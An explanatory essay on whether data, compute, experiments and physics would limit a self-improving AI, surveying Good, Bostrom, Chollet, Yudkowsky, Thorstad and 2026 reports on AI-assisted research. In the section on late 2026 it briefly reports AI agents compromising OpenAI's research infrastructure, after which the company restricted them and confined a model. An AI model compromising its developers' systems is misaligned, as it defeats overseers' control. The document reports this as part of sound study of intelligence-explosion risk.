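# Would the environment or the internet limit a self-improving AI's growth?

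## The claim and how an AI's surroundings differ from a person's

Recursive self-improvement is when an artificial intelligence (AI) helps make a better AI, which then helps make a still better one. An intelligence explosion is self-improvement that keeps getting faster until AI far surpasses human ability. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether the first would lead to the second. The question has recently become practical because AI systems now help build their successors.

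Much of the disagreement is about the AI's environment, meaning everything it depends on outside its own program, including data, computing power, networks, laboratories, money, people and institutions. Those who expect an intelligence explosion usually think the environment would do little to slow it. The strongest version of their claim is that people get little out of the world's libraries and machines because each person is slow, mortal and limited to one brain, and that the same resources could support much faster growth. On this view, a program that could use them directly would meet few obstacles until it was far beyond human ability, and it would be better equipped than people to get around the ones it met. Sceptics reply that data, experiments, chips, electricity, money or physics would slow or stop this growth. The disagreement stems from a more general one, which François Chollet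 and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued in print, over whether people owe their achievements to their brains or to their surroundings.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the case twice. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, with human forms appearing only in the last million. He concluded that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to then undergo an "explosive" development, far faster than any before, and guessed that this would happen in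 1978.

Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, condensed the argument into the few lines that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". It would be the last invention that people need ever make. *Technological Singularity*, an essay that reprints the passage, includes a proviso that other quotations omit, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument is unaffected because it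 only concerns what would happen once the machine existed.

The weak point in Good's claim is the word "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name two ways the explosion might fail to follow. Ideas may become harder to find, so that each better machine faces a harder design problem than the last. Or the process may hit a bottleneck, an input whose shortage limits the result no matter how much the other inputs increase. Good's premise covers only what the machine can design, not how long the design takes, what it takes to build, or how much better the new machine is.

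Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when one input rises by one per cent. Here the result is the flow of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. (Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them or test research ideas.) If algorithmic efficiency doubles while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. With an elasticity of 0.5, improvements arrive about 1.4 times as fast. But they add to a base twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 30 per cent, and it falls again with every further doubling. With an elasticity of 1.2, improvements arrive 2.3 times as fast and the growth rate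 rises by 15 per cent.

When the elasticity is above one, progress speeds up even if outside inputs such as human labour or computing power don't grow. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their elasticity is the total across every feedback loop, including the one in which better AI does better research. Progress might still slow down even if AI did all the research. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which ability goes to infinity in a finite time, a much stricter sense than Good's.

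A software intelligence explosion comes from better programs and training methods alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. It would bypass factories and power stations, the slowest parts of the environment. Whether it could happen depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A laboratory with a million thinkers and enough chips for only ten experiments would do well if thought could replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck, and another million thinkers would add very little.

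### What grows, and what would count as a limit

An AI can grow in ability, by learning to solve new problems, or in reach, by running as more copies or gaining the use of more money and machines. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and uses "optimization power" to include the agent's allies and resources as well. The distinction is useful because a given shortage rarely limits both equally. Running out of good training data would limit ability, but people could still start more copies. A shortage of electricity would limit the number of copies immediately and ability only later, by preventing training runs and experiments. Growth in ability or reach can also increase the other. A thousand copies working on AI research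 may find a better training method, and a more able model earns more money for chips.

Limits also differ in strength. Some only slow growth. A chip factory takes years to build, for example, but work on the next one can begin once it is finished. Other limits cap growth, as the speed of light caps how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange signals, though a cap may be too high to matter to anyone alive today. To defeat Good's conclusion, a limit has to stop growth below or near the human level. Evidence that a limit exists therefore settles little unless we also know how soon growth would reach it and whether growth would then stop or only slow down.

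Good himself considered the strongest kind of limit, a ceiling on machine intelligence. In 1962 he allowed that machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work that combines modest intelligence with an immense memory, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In one of his notes, he suggested a possible cause for a ceiling. A brain beyond a certain size, real or artificial, might run into problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as firms and countries can.

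For decades, experiments suggested that self-improving programs had a low ceiling. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes what researchers had come to call the bootstrap fallacy, the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself without end. Program after program had learned for a while and then stopped improving, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to succeeding. Hall adds that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it, and that humans might have a ceiling too. He nonetheless concluded that machines could get past such a ceiling by working together as scientists do. Any one scientist has a poor memory and eventually dies, but there seems to be no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn, and whoever can build a machine equal to one person can build a community of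 them. This solution works only as far as the environment can supply the machines.

### One person and many copies

The claim that an AI's surroundings would do little to limit its growth rests on a comparison with a person's. A person has one body and one working life, reads slowly, and cannot copy what they know into anyone else. Sotala's paper is the fullest list of the ways a digital mind would differ. It covers both AI and "uploads", hypothetical human minds transferred to a computer, and groups their advantages under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human handicaps such as biases and faulty rules of thumb.

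The clearest difference is that a digital mind can be copied. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, and by the figures Sotala used, an American family spent 216,000 to 252,000 dollars on the first eighteen years. A digital mind can be copied as fast as its files can, the copy starts with everything the original had learned, and the only cost is the hardware to run it. *Digital Minds* quotes a forecast by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that such minds could multiply exponentially or faster "until limited by other constraints", and the dispute is about those constraints.

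An AI might also think faster than a person. Sotala points out that a mind only 10 per cent faster than an equal rival gains more than an extra month every year. Hall imagined a human-level program running a thousand times faster than a person, and estimated that it could take a college course in ten minutes, write a book in two or three hours, and read an average book in one second. The reading estimate is generous, since at 250 words a minute an 80,000-word book takes a person over five hours, and a thousandth of that is about 19 seconds. His final claim is more questionable. He said the program could produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, "complete with all the learning, growth, and experience involved". A faster mind can read and write faster, but experience often comes at the pace of whatever one is experiencing. The writer Kevin Kelly has made a similar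 objection, that faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes.

More processors do not always mean more speed. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the speed-up from *n* processors as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If that fraction is 95 per cent, a thousand processors finish the job a little under 20 times faster than one would, and even a million would not reach 20 times. The standard reply, from John Gustafson, is that the parallel part tends to grow with the amount of data, so extra processors let people solve larger problems even when they cannot solve the original one much faster. Training a language model fits Gustafson's description well. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) scaled training of their largest model from 384 processor tiles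 to 12,288 on the Aurora supercomputer and kept about 90 per cent of the ideal efficiency, so 32 times the hardware did roughly 29 times the work.

AIs could also communicate more directly than people do. Good remarked in 1962 that machines could link up and act as one, whereas human committees depend on "the slow medium of speech", and that with tight enough links it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. Sotala goes further and describes minds that can learn a skill once and pass it to all the others as a module. This is partly true of present-day AI. When a developer retrains a model, every copy of the new version has the new skill, but moving a single skill between two differently built models is harder because their internal numbers do not correspond. A program can also send commands straight to databases, software and other computers without a screen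 or keyboard, though this helps only with the parts of the world that already have a digital connection.

Of the advantages Sotala lists, self-modification is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion and the least certain. Better algorithms can greatly improve performance. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. But human programmers made those gains, on a problem they understood. Sotala says that most of his list assumes minds that are easy to understand and modify. A modern model consists of billions of learned numbers, and an AI could have the file and still be far from knowing which of them to change. His fallback is trial and error, in which a mind makes thousands of altered copies, tests them and deletes the failures. That could work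 without much understanding, but every test uses compute that the AI must get from its environment.

A single person may also be the wrong comparison. Corporations and universities already outdo any individual, and Sotala discusses the objection that AI would merely give such organisations more of the same power. He replies that adding people lets an organisation do more work in parallel but not think faster, and that large organisations grow inefficient and fall prey to interest groups within them. Still, an AI differs less from an organisation than from a person, since a research institute has many bodies, outlives its members and owns computers.

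### A lifetime of reading

Reading is the one activity where the comparison can be made in figures. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day, for 60 years would read 120,000 words a day, about 44 million a year and about 2.6 billion in total, which is more than almost anyone manages. Vooturi and colleagues trained two small research models on a collection of 4 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, the collection holds about 3 trillion words, or over 1,100 such lifetimes of reading. The models have one billion and seven billion adjustable numbers, which is small by the standards of 2026, so the figure is best taken as a minimum for the text needed to train large models.

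The ratio only measures intake, though, and people learn far more from each word than models do. They have much higher sample efficiency, meaning they need far fewer examples to master something. A student can become competent in a subject after a few dozen books, partly because she chooses what to read next, asks questions and can connect the words to a lifetime of seeing and handling things. Much of what a model takes in also repeats earlier material.

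Any big university has 1,100 readers, and together they could cover the same ground. But they could not combine it all in one mind, because each would have to tell the others what he had read. The example therefore supports the claim about breadth and pooling knowledge. It counts against the claim about dependence, because a learner that needs trillions of words is more exposed to a shortage of words than one that can manage with millions.

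### Resources that wait to be used

Bostrom's contribution was to ask what happens when a mind with these advantages arrives in a world already full of books and computers. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, sets out his model in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Here optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, a narrower sense than Sotala's, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang is a stock of existing, unused resources, which keeps recalcitrance low while it lasts. Sotala had described a hardware overhang, in which software lags behind hardware, so that when someone writes the right program there is far more computing power available than it needs. Bostrom applied the same idea to content. An AI that reached human level could quickly read what civilisation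 has written and become much more capable without any change to its design. Partly for these reasons, he thought the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, although he did not exclude decades.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected by asking why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a similar point about hardware, arguing that any AI that showed promise would already be running near the limit of what its developers could provide, because they would not pass up the profit. Defenders gave two replies. The first was that the ability to use a resource might arrive suddenly, for instance if a less capable system could not really read at all, though the commenter who suggested this conceded that the sudden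 jump would then need its own explanation. The second was that a newly capable AI might earn or steal resources that its makers lacked, which seems plausible if the makers are a handful of people in a basement, but much less so for a project on the scale of a government programme.

The history of language models mostly supports the objectors on content, because developers trained the models on the internet first and their ability came from that training. Part of the argument about hardware still holds. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running it on one, so under ideal conditions the chips that trained a model on 4 trillion tokens could run it over another 12 trillion in the same time. A developer that finishes a training run therefore already has the hardware to run a large population of copies. But an overhang is a one-time surplus. It can make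 early growth fast, but later growth depends on how fast the environment supplies more resources.

### AI's part in its own development in late 2026

In Bostrom's model, crossover is the point beyond which an AI's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. *Superintelligence 6* shows how far a useful tool can be from that point. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent half a per cent of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and Google's next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast.

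OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for every human workday. The agents write code, monitor training runs and repair research infrastructure. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported newer company figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour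 research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. It is harder to measure how much the agents speed up progress than how much work they do.

The same OpenAI report gives a small example of the environment constraining AI development. The company discovered in the summer that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it confined a model called Astra to more secure systems, and within a week the computing time for Astra-class work had fallen by a further 59 per cent. Researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop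 by moving chips to other models, so total computing time was nearly unchanged.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Data may also limit a self-improving AI, since the stock of human writing is finite. Developers can add synthetic data, which is generated by an AI rather than recorded from people or the world, and training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error from an automatic score. Experiments may slow growth too, because some take as long as a cell takes to divide or a material to wear out. Compute may run short both for testing ideas and for running copies of the AI, and adding more requires money and an industry that can build chips and power stations. Networks would give an AI access to other people's machines and knowledge, but only where the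 owners allow it or fail to prevent it. The outermost limits are physics and the mathematics of what algorithms can do.

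## The argument that surroundings, not brains, limit intelligence

Each of these limits concerns a single input, but François Chollet made a more general case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, argued that a mind can only become as intelligent as its surroundings allow, so improving the mind alone achieves little. Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Many of the arguments people still use on either side appear in that exchange.

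### Chollet's case

Chollet objects to picturing intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could make cleverer without changing its surroundings. He starts from the no-free-lunch theorem in search and learning, according to which no method beats random guessing when averaged across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. He argues that a Go program is good at Go, an octopus at being an octopus and a human at being a human, and that each can be called intelligent only in relation to the problem it solves.

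Chollet also argues that a mind's development depends on its body and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control it, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild do not learn to speak even after they return to society, though Chollet admits that the evidence is scarce. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet compares tuning a brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which does not raise output if everything else stays the same.

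He also argues that if brains decided how much people could achieve, those with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power and would solve the great open problems. They don't, so he infers that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. In his view, civilisation is what really solves problems, because most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. He thinks nobody could build a human-level AI alone. Billions of people working over thousands of years may manage it, but the AI would then be one more contributor to civilisation, and could not design something more intelligent than itself any more than a person can.

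Chollet ends his essay by arguing that self-improving systems are common but do not grow explosively. Robots make better robots, empires use what they conquer to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. But improving one part of such a system makes another part the bottleneck, and opposing forces arise. His main example is science. As knowledge grows, training takes longer, specialities get narrower and researchers find it harder to co-ordinate. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He expected AI to improve at the same roughly linear pace.

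### The no-free-lunch theorem in an orderly world

The theorem is true, but it is about an average over all possible worlds, and almost all of those worlds have no order. Suppose someone flips a coin three times. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, getting two heads first doesn't help you predict the third flip, because HHH is as likely as HHT. The same is true after a thousand heads. Any rule for predicting the next flip will be right half the time on average, because for every sequence where it succeeds there is another where it fails.

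Yudkowsky contrasts this with Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after *M* heads and *N* tails the probability that the next flip is heads is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives a 1/2 probability of heads. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. After a thousand heads and no tails it gives 1,001/1,002, while someone who thought all sequences equally likely would still answer 1/2. The rule starts with no knowledge of the particular coin, yet within a couple of hundred flips it predicts about as well as someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. If the coin is fair, the rule's predictions are only slightly worse than those of someone who assumed so from the start.

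Laplace's rule misses some patterns. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, it keeps predicting about 1/2, though a person would soon notice the alternation. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run, is more general still. It considers every sequence a computer could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Yudkowsky argues that these methods fall into a rough order of generality, judged by how many kinds of regularity they can find in a world like ours. An AI could be well above people in that order and still be unable to solve every conceivable problem.

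Specialists in learning theory had already objected to this use of the theorem. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, called its assumption absurd when applied to real situations. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, examined the assumption in a version of the theorem where every learner gets exactly half of the unseen examples right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them yes or no. Nearly all of those labellings are random noise, which no short program can reproduce. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, whereas real data usually compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks found patterns that held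 for new examples, although the tables had no spatial layout. This is evidence that one learner can be useful in unrelated fields, though not that it will excel in all of them.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) conceded that the theorem's "every possible problem" does not describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He kept the narrower claim that people are specialists, and gave better evidence for it. People find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He also saw no reason in principle why human learning efficiency should be an upper bound.

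Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues have since revived the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They reason that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough. Yet one of their main examples is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, and computers now beat him easily. Human specialisation therefore does little to support Chollet's conclusion. Evolution did not select people for AI research, so they are unlikely to be near the best possible at it, and a program that specialised in AI research might improve itself without being general.

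### Children, geniuses and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation for why children who grow up without culture don't develop normally. Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. Evolution likewise produced a visual system that needs light in childhood to develop properly. The brain's need for some input doesn't show how much of its ability comes from that input, or whether an engineer could supply it another way. Neglect also harms children in many ways besides depriving them of culture. A language model is not much like a child raised without culture, because its training gives it whatever part of an upbringing text can convey.

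Yudkowsky's reply about geniuses is stronger. Einstein did not have a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and he cannot have had much mental machinery that they lacked. If an ability depends on ten parts, and each is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand has all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species. People's minds are therefore very alike, and the differences among them are a poor guide to minds of another design. Yudkowsky adds that Chollet's reasoning would also imply that no human could walk on the Moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

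But the comparison with chimpanzees also supports Chollet's argument. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years and spent nearly all of them without writing. A better brain made the Moon landing possible, but people with that brain still needed most of those years to accumulate the knowledge and tools. Yudkowsky answers that a more powerful mind could accumulate them much faster. The two disagree mainly about how much faster, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that.

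In a blog post responding to Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet about individuals. He wrote that some people have greatly influenced history, but typically not through intelligence alone, and cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy who ended up in obscurity. But he also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. An AI company with many copies of a model has something closer to that population than to a single prodigy, so the careers of prodigies are weak evidence about what AI could do.

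### Go and the problems that keep their own score

Chollet's claim about civilisation requires that no single agent could get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that earlier versions began by imitating 100,000 games between strong amateurs. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules, played against itself, and in three days found strategies that human players had missed in thousands of years. It won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated a human champion. Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who co-ordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. To Yudkowsky, the result suggests that human brains combine poorly when speech is the only link between them.

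He also uses AlphaGo Zero to support his argument about experience. He agrees that a mind needs some experience to get from a general method to skill at a particular problem, but says it doesn't follow that the mind needs a lot, or that getting it takes decades. The example supports only the claim about time. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, so the program needed the equivalent of about 22 lifetimes of play. The example does show that a program can get a lot of experience quickly when a computer can generate it.

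Go is ideal for learning through self-play because its rules are exact, a computer can simulate them perfectly, and every game ends with a score. Most real-world problems have none of these features. A program cannot learn through self-play whether a drug is safe, and however fast it runs, it must wait for patients' bodies to respond. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that with unlimited training data, even a crude system can master a game because the data covers nearly every situation, but the system gets no better at unfamiliar problems. He knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games.

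That last remark is out of date. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, and by July 2026 an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. But mathematics is like Go in that a computer can check the answer. A computer can only partly check AI research. It can show whether code runs, and a test can score a new training method, but the test uses chips, and someone has to judge whether a higher score means a better model.

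Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, returns to Chollet's question of who is doing the improving by asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. As long as people choose the problems, design the tests and pay for the chips, a company that uses AI is improving itself, much as Chollet would expect. That is a fair description of AI development in 2026, but it leaves open how much of the company's work AI could take over.

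### Bottlenecks and linear progress

In an AI Podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet granted that self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but denied that self-improvement leads to an explosion. Yudkowsky's quickest rebuttal is the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite many shortages because people find ways around them. This refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially, but it is far from proving an explosion, because an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 234 years to grow a thousandfold.

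Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to find inside a single AI. Barak instead thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build new computers, and physicists now run simulations on computers. Barak expects better tools to sustain this acceleration, and thinks treating algorithms as a new species is no more helpful than treating the weather as a god. The best answer to him is that a tool needing less and less human help to produce the next tool would speed up progress just as much as a new species would.

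There is no agreed unit of scientific progress, so it is hard to prove that progress is linear or accelerating. Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, thinks both sides may be measuring the wrong thing. He describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, he argues, because researchers who use the same models will tend to have the same ideas. He also points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster but still need engineers. He expects AI to do any task people can specify, while people do the essential work between tasks and so remain the bottleneck. That would change once AI could do the work between tasks too, and Narayanan allows that AI agents may soon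 overcome their current weaknesses in creativity and judgment.

Yudkowsky accepts that there would be bottlenecks. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster and had access to computers, but could not do new experiments in physics or biology, progress might be only 50 times as fast. If instead the computers were 1,000 times faster and the researchers were unchanged, progress would probably be at most five times as fast.

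Even the factor of 50 would fit a year's progress into about a week, but it implies steeply diminishing returns to thinking speed. If the relationship follows a power law, the elasticity of progress with respect to thinking speed is about 0.57, so each doubling of speed makes progress about 48 per cent faster. If better AI helped research only by thinking faster, this would be too low for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires a total elasticity above one. But a better AI should also have better ideas, so the guess does not settle whether acceleration would sustain itself. Someone can therefore expect an intelligence explosion and still expect an AI to lose 95 per cent of its extra speed to limits in its surroundings.

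Yudkowsky also accepts that physics sets an outer limit, but he warns against a fallacy he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit is no protection against one. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely observes that there must be a limit, and much of Chollet's essay goes no further. His premises show that every mind depends on its surroundings, but they would still be true if an AI could get a thousand times more out of those surroundings than people do. Neither he nor Yudkowsky measures how tight the limit is. Yudkowsky asks why an AI could not absorb the internet, beat the stock market or design new proteins. These are good questions, but they don't rule out a tight limit.

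### Thorstad's doubts about the growth rate

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improvement will then accelerate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of the claim therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

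Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth seldom lasts. In a famous model from 1960, the world's population became infinite by 2026. He expects shortages and physical limits to slow AI too, and a single bottleneck would be enough to do so. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Bostrom had supported his model by assuming that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on it.

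This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but the same figures also support the opposing view. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is only about 7 per cent a year, yet it kept chips doubling every two years or so. A population of AI researchers could grow much faster than that while there were chips to run it. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever works on it. He is right that each discovery would be harder than the last, but research effort could grow too. The history of chips cannot show whether effort would grow faster than difficulty, because better chips did not do the research themselves.

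Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject any single linear scale of intelligence, since an AI can be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others. If they are right, it may be meaningless to ask whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially. That would undermine both this part of Thorstad's case and predictions that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

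The best answer to Thorstad is that AI could leave people far behind without growing in the way he describes. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, supports him on hyperbolic growth, which it finds harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Each cycle of the feedback loop would have to get shorter, with its length falling rapidly towards zero. But the paper also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential and do not reach infinity in a finite time. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense therefore does not require growth that reaches infinity.

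Thorstad claims only that defenders of such growth have not met their burden of proof, not that it is impossible. The burden is heavier the more implausible the claim was to begin with, and opinion on how plausible it is has shifted. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Expert opinion is weak evidence about growth rates, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has also estimated that Anthropic's models improved in one year by as much as they would previously have done in two. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. An objection Thorstad made to the philosopher David Chalmers also applies to a single year of fast progress.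 Chalmers argued from Alan Turing's achievements that better designers produce proportionately better machines, and Thorstad objected that one point on a curve cannot show that fast growth will last.

### Chollet's later position

Chollet has since shifted his argument from the limits imposed by surroundings towards a limit on intelligence itself. In March 2026 he wrote on social media that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where at some point further improvement hardly matters. He thought clever people were not quite at that point. Machines would have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, he wrote, but people could get most of these from external tools. He still expects AI to advance. The Decoder reports his view that scaling up models has run its course and that the field is moving towards systems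 that can adapt to new problems on their own.

The new position fits his 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill. Efficiency can have a maximum, and people might be close to it, although he has not shown that they are. But skill also depends on how much experience the system gets, so a limit on efficiency would not by itself limit skill. A machine that learned no more efficiently than people do could still become far more capable than they are if it had thousands of times as much experience and kept learning new things from it.

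## Whether existing and machine-made data are enough

Language models have got most of their experience from the internet, which includes encyclopaedias, textbooks, news, arguments, instruction manuals and a great deal of computer code. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of this text, and so picks up facts, languages and some ability to reason. But the supply of such text is finite.

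### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is still the latest full estimate. It excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training a model on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues thought it 80 per cent likely that developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on commercial choices. A developer that wants a model to be cheap to run will train a smaller one on more text than would otherwise be ideal, and so exhaust the stock sooner.

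The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and says training sets are already approaching it. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated about 10 trillion in 2022, when they expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. They later raised the estimate fivefold because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than books and scientific papers. They raised it by a further two to five times because other research had found that models could be trained repeatedly on the same text with little loss. Most of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from what counts as usable text. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), training sets typically hold between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. The top of that range is twice the lower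 estimate of the stock but only 7 per cent of the higher one.

Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used the whole stock of text. They could train larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would keep bringing gains until training compute had grown by up to a hundredfold. Developers could also use other kinds of data. The *International AI Safety Report* puts video at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens and the output of internet-connected sensors at 10¹⁷ tokens a year, over 300 times the larger estimate for text. But token counts don't measure how much a model could learn from the data, and a year of thermostat readings, for example, would teach it very little about designing an experiment.

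### What the text leaves out

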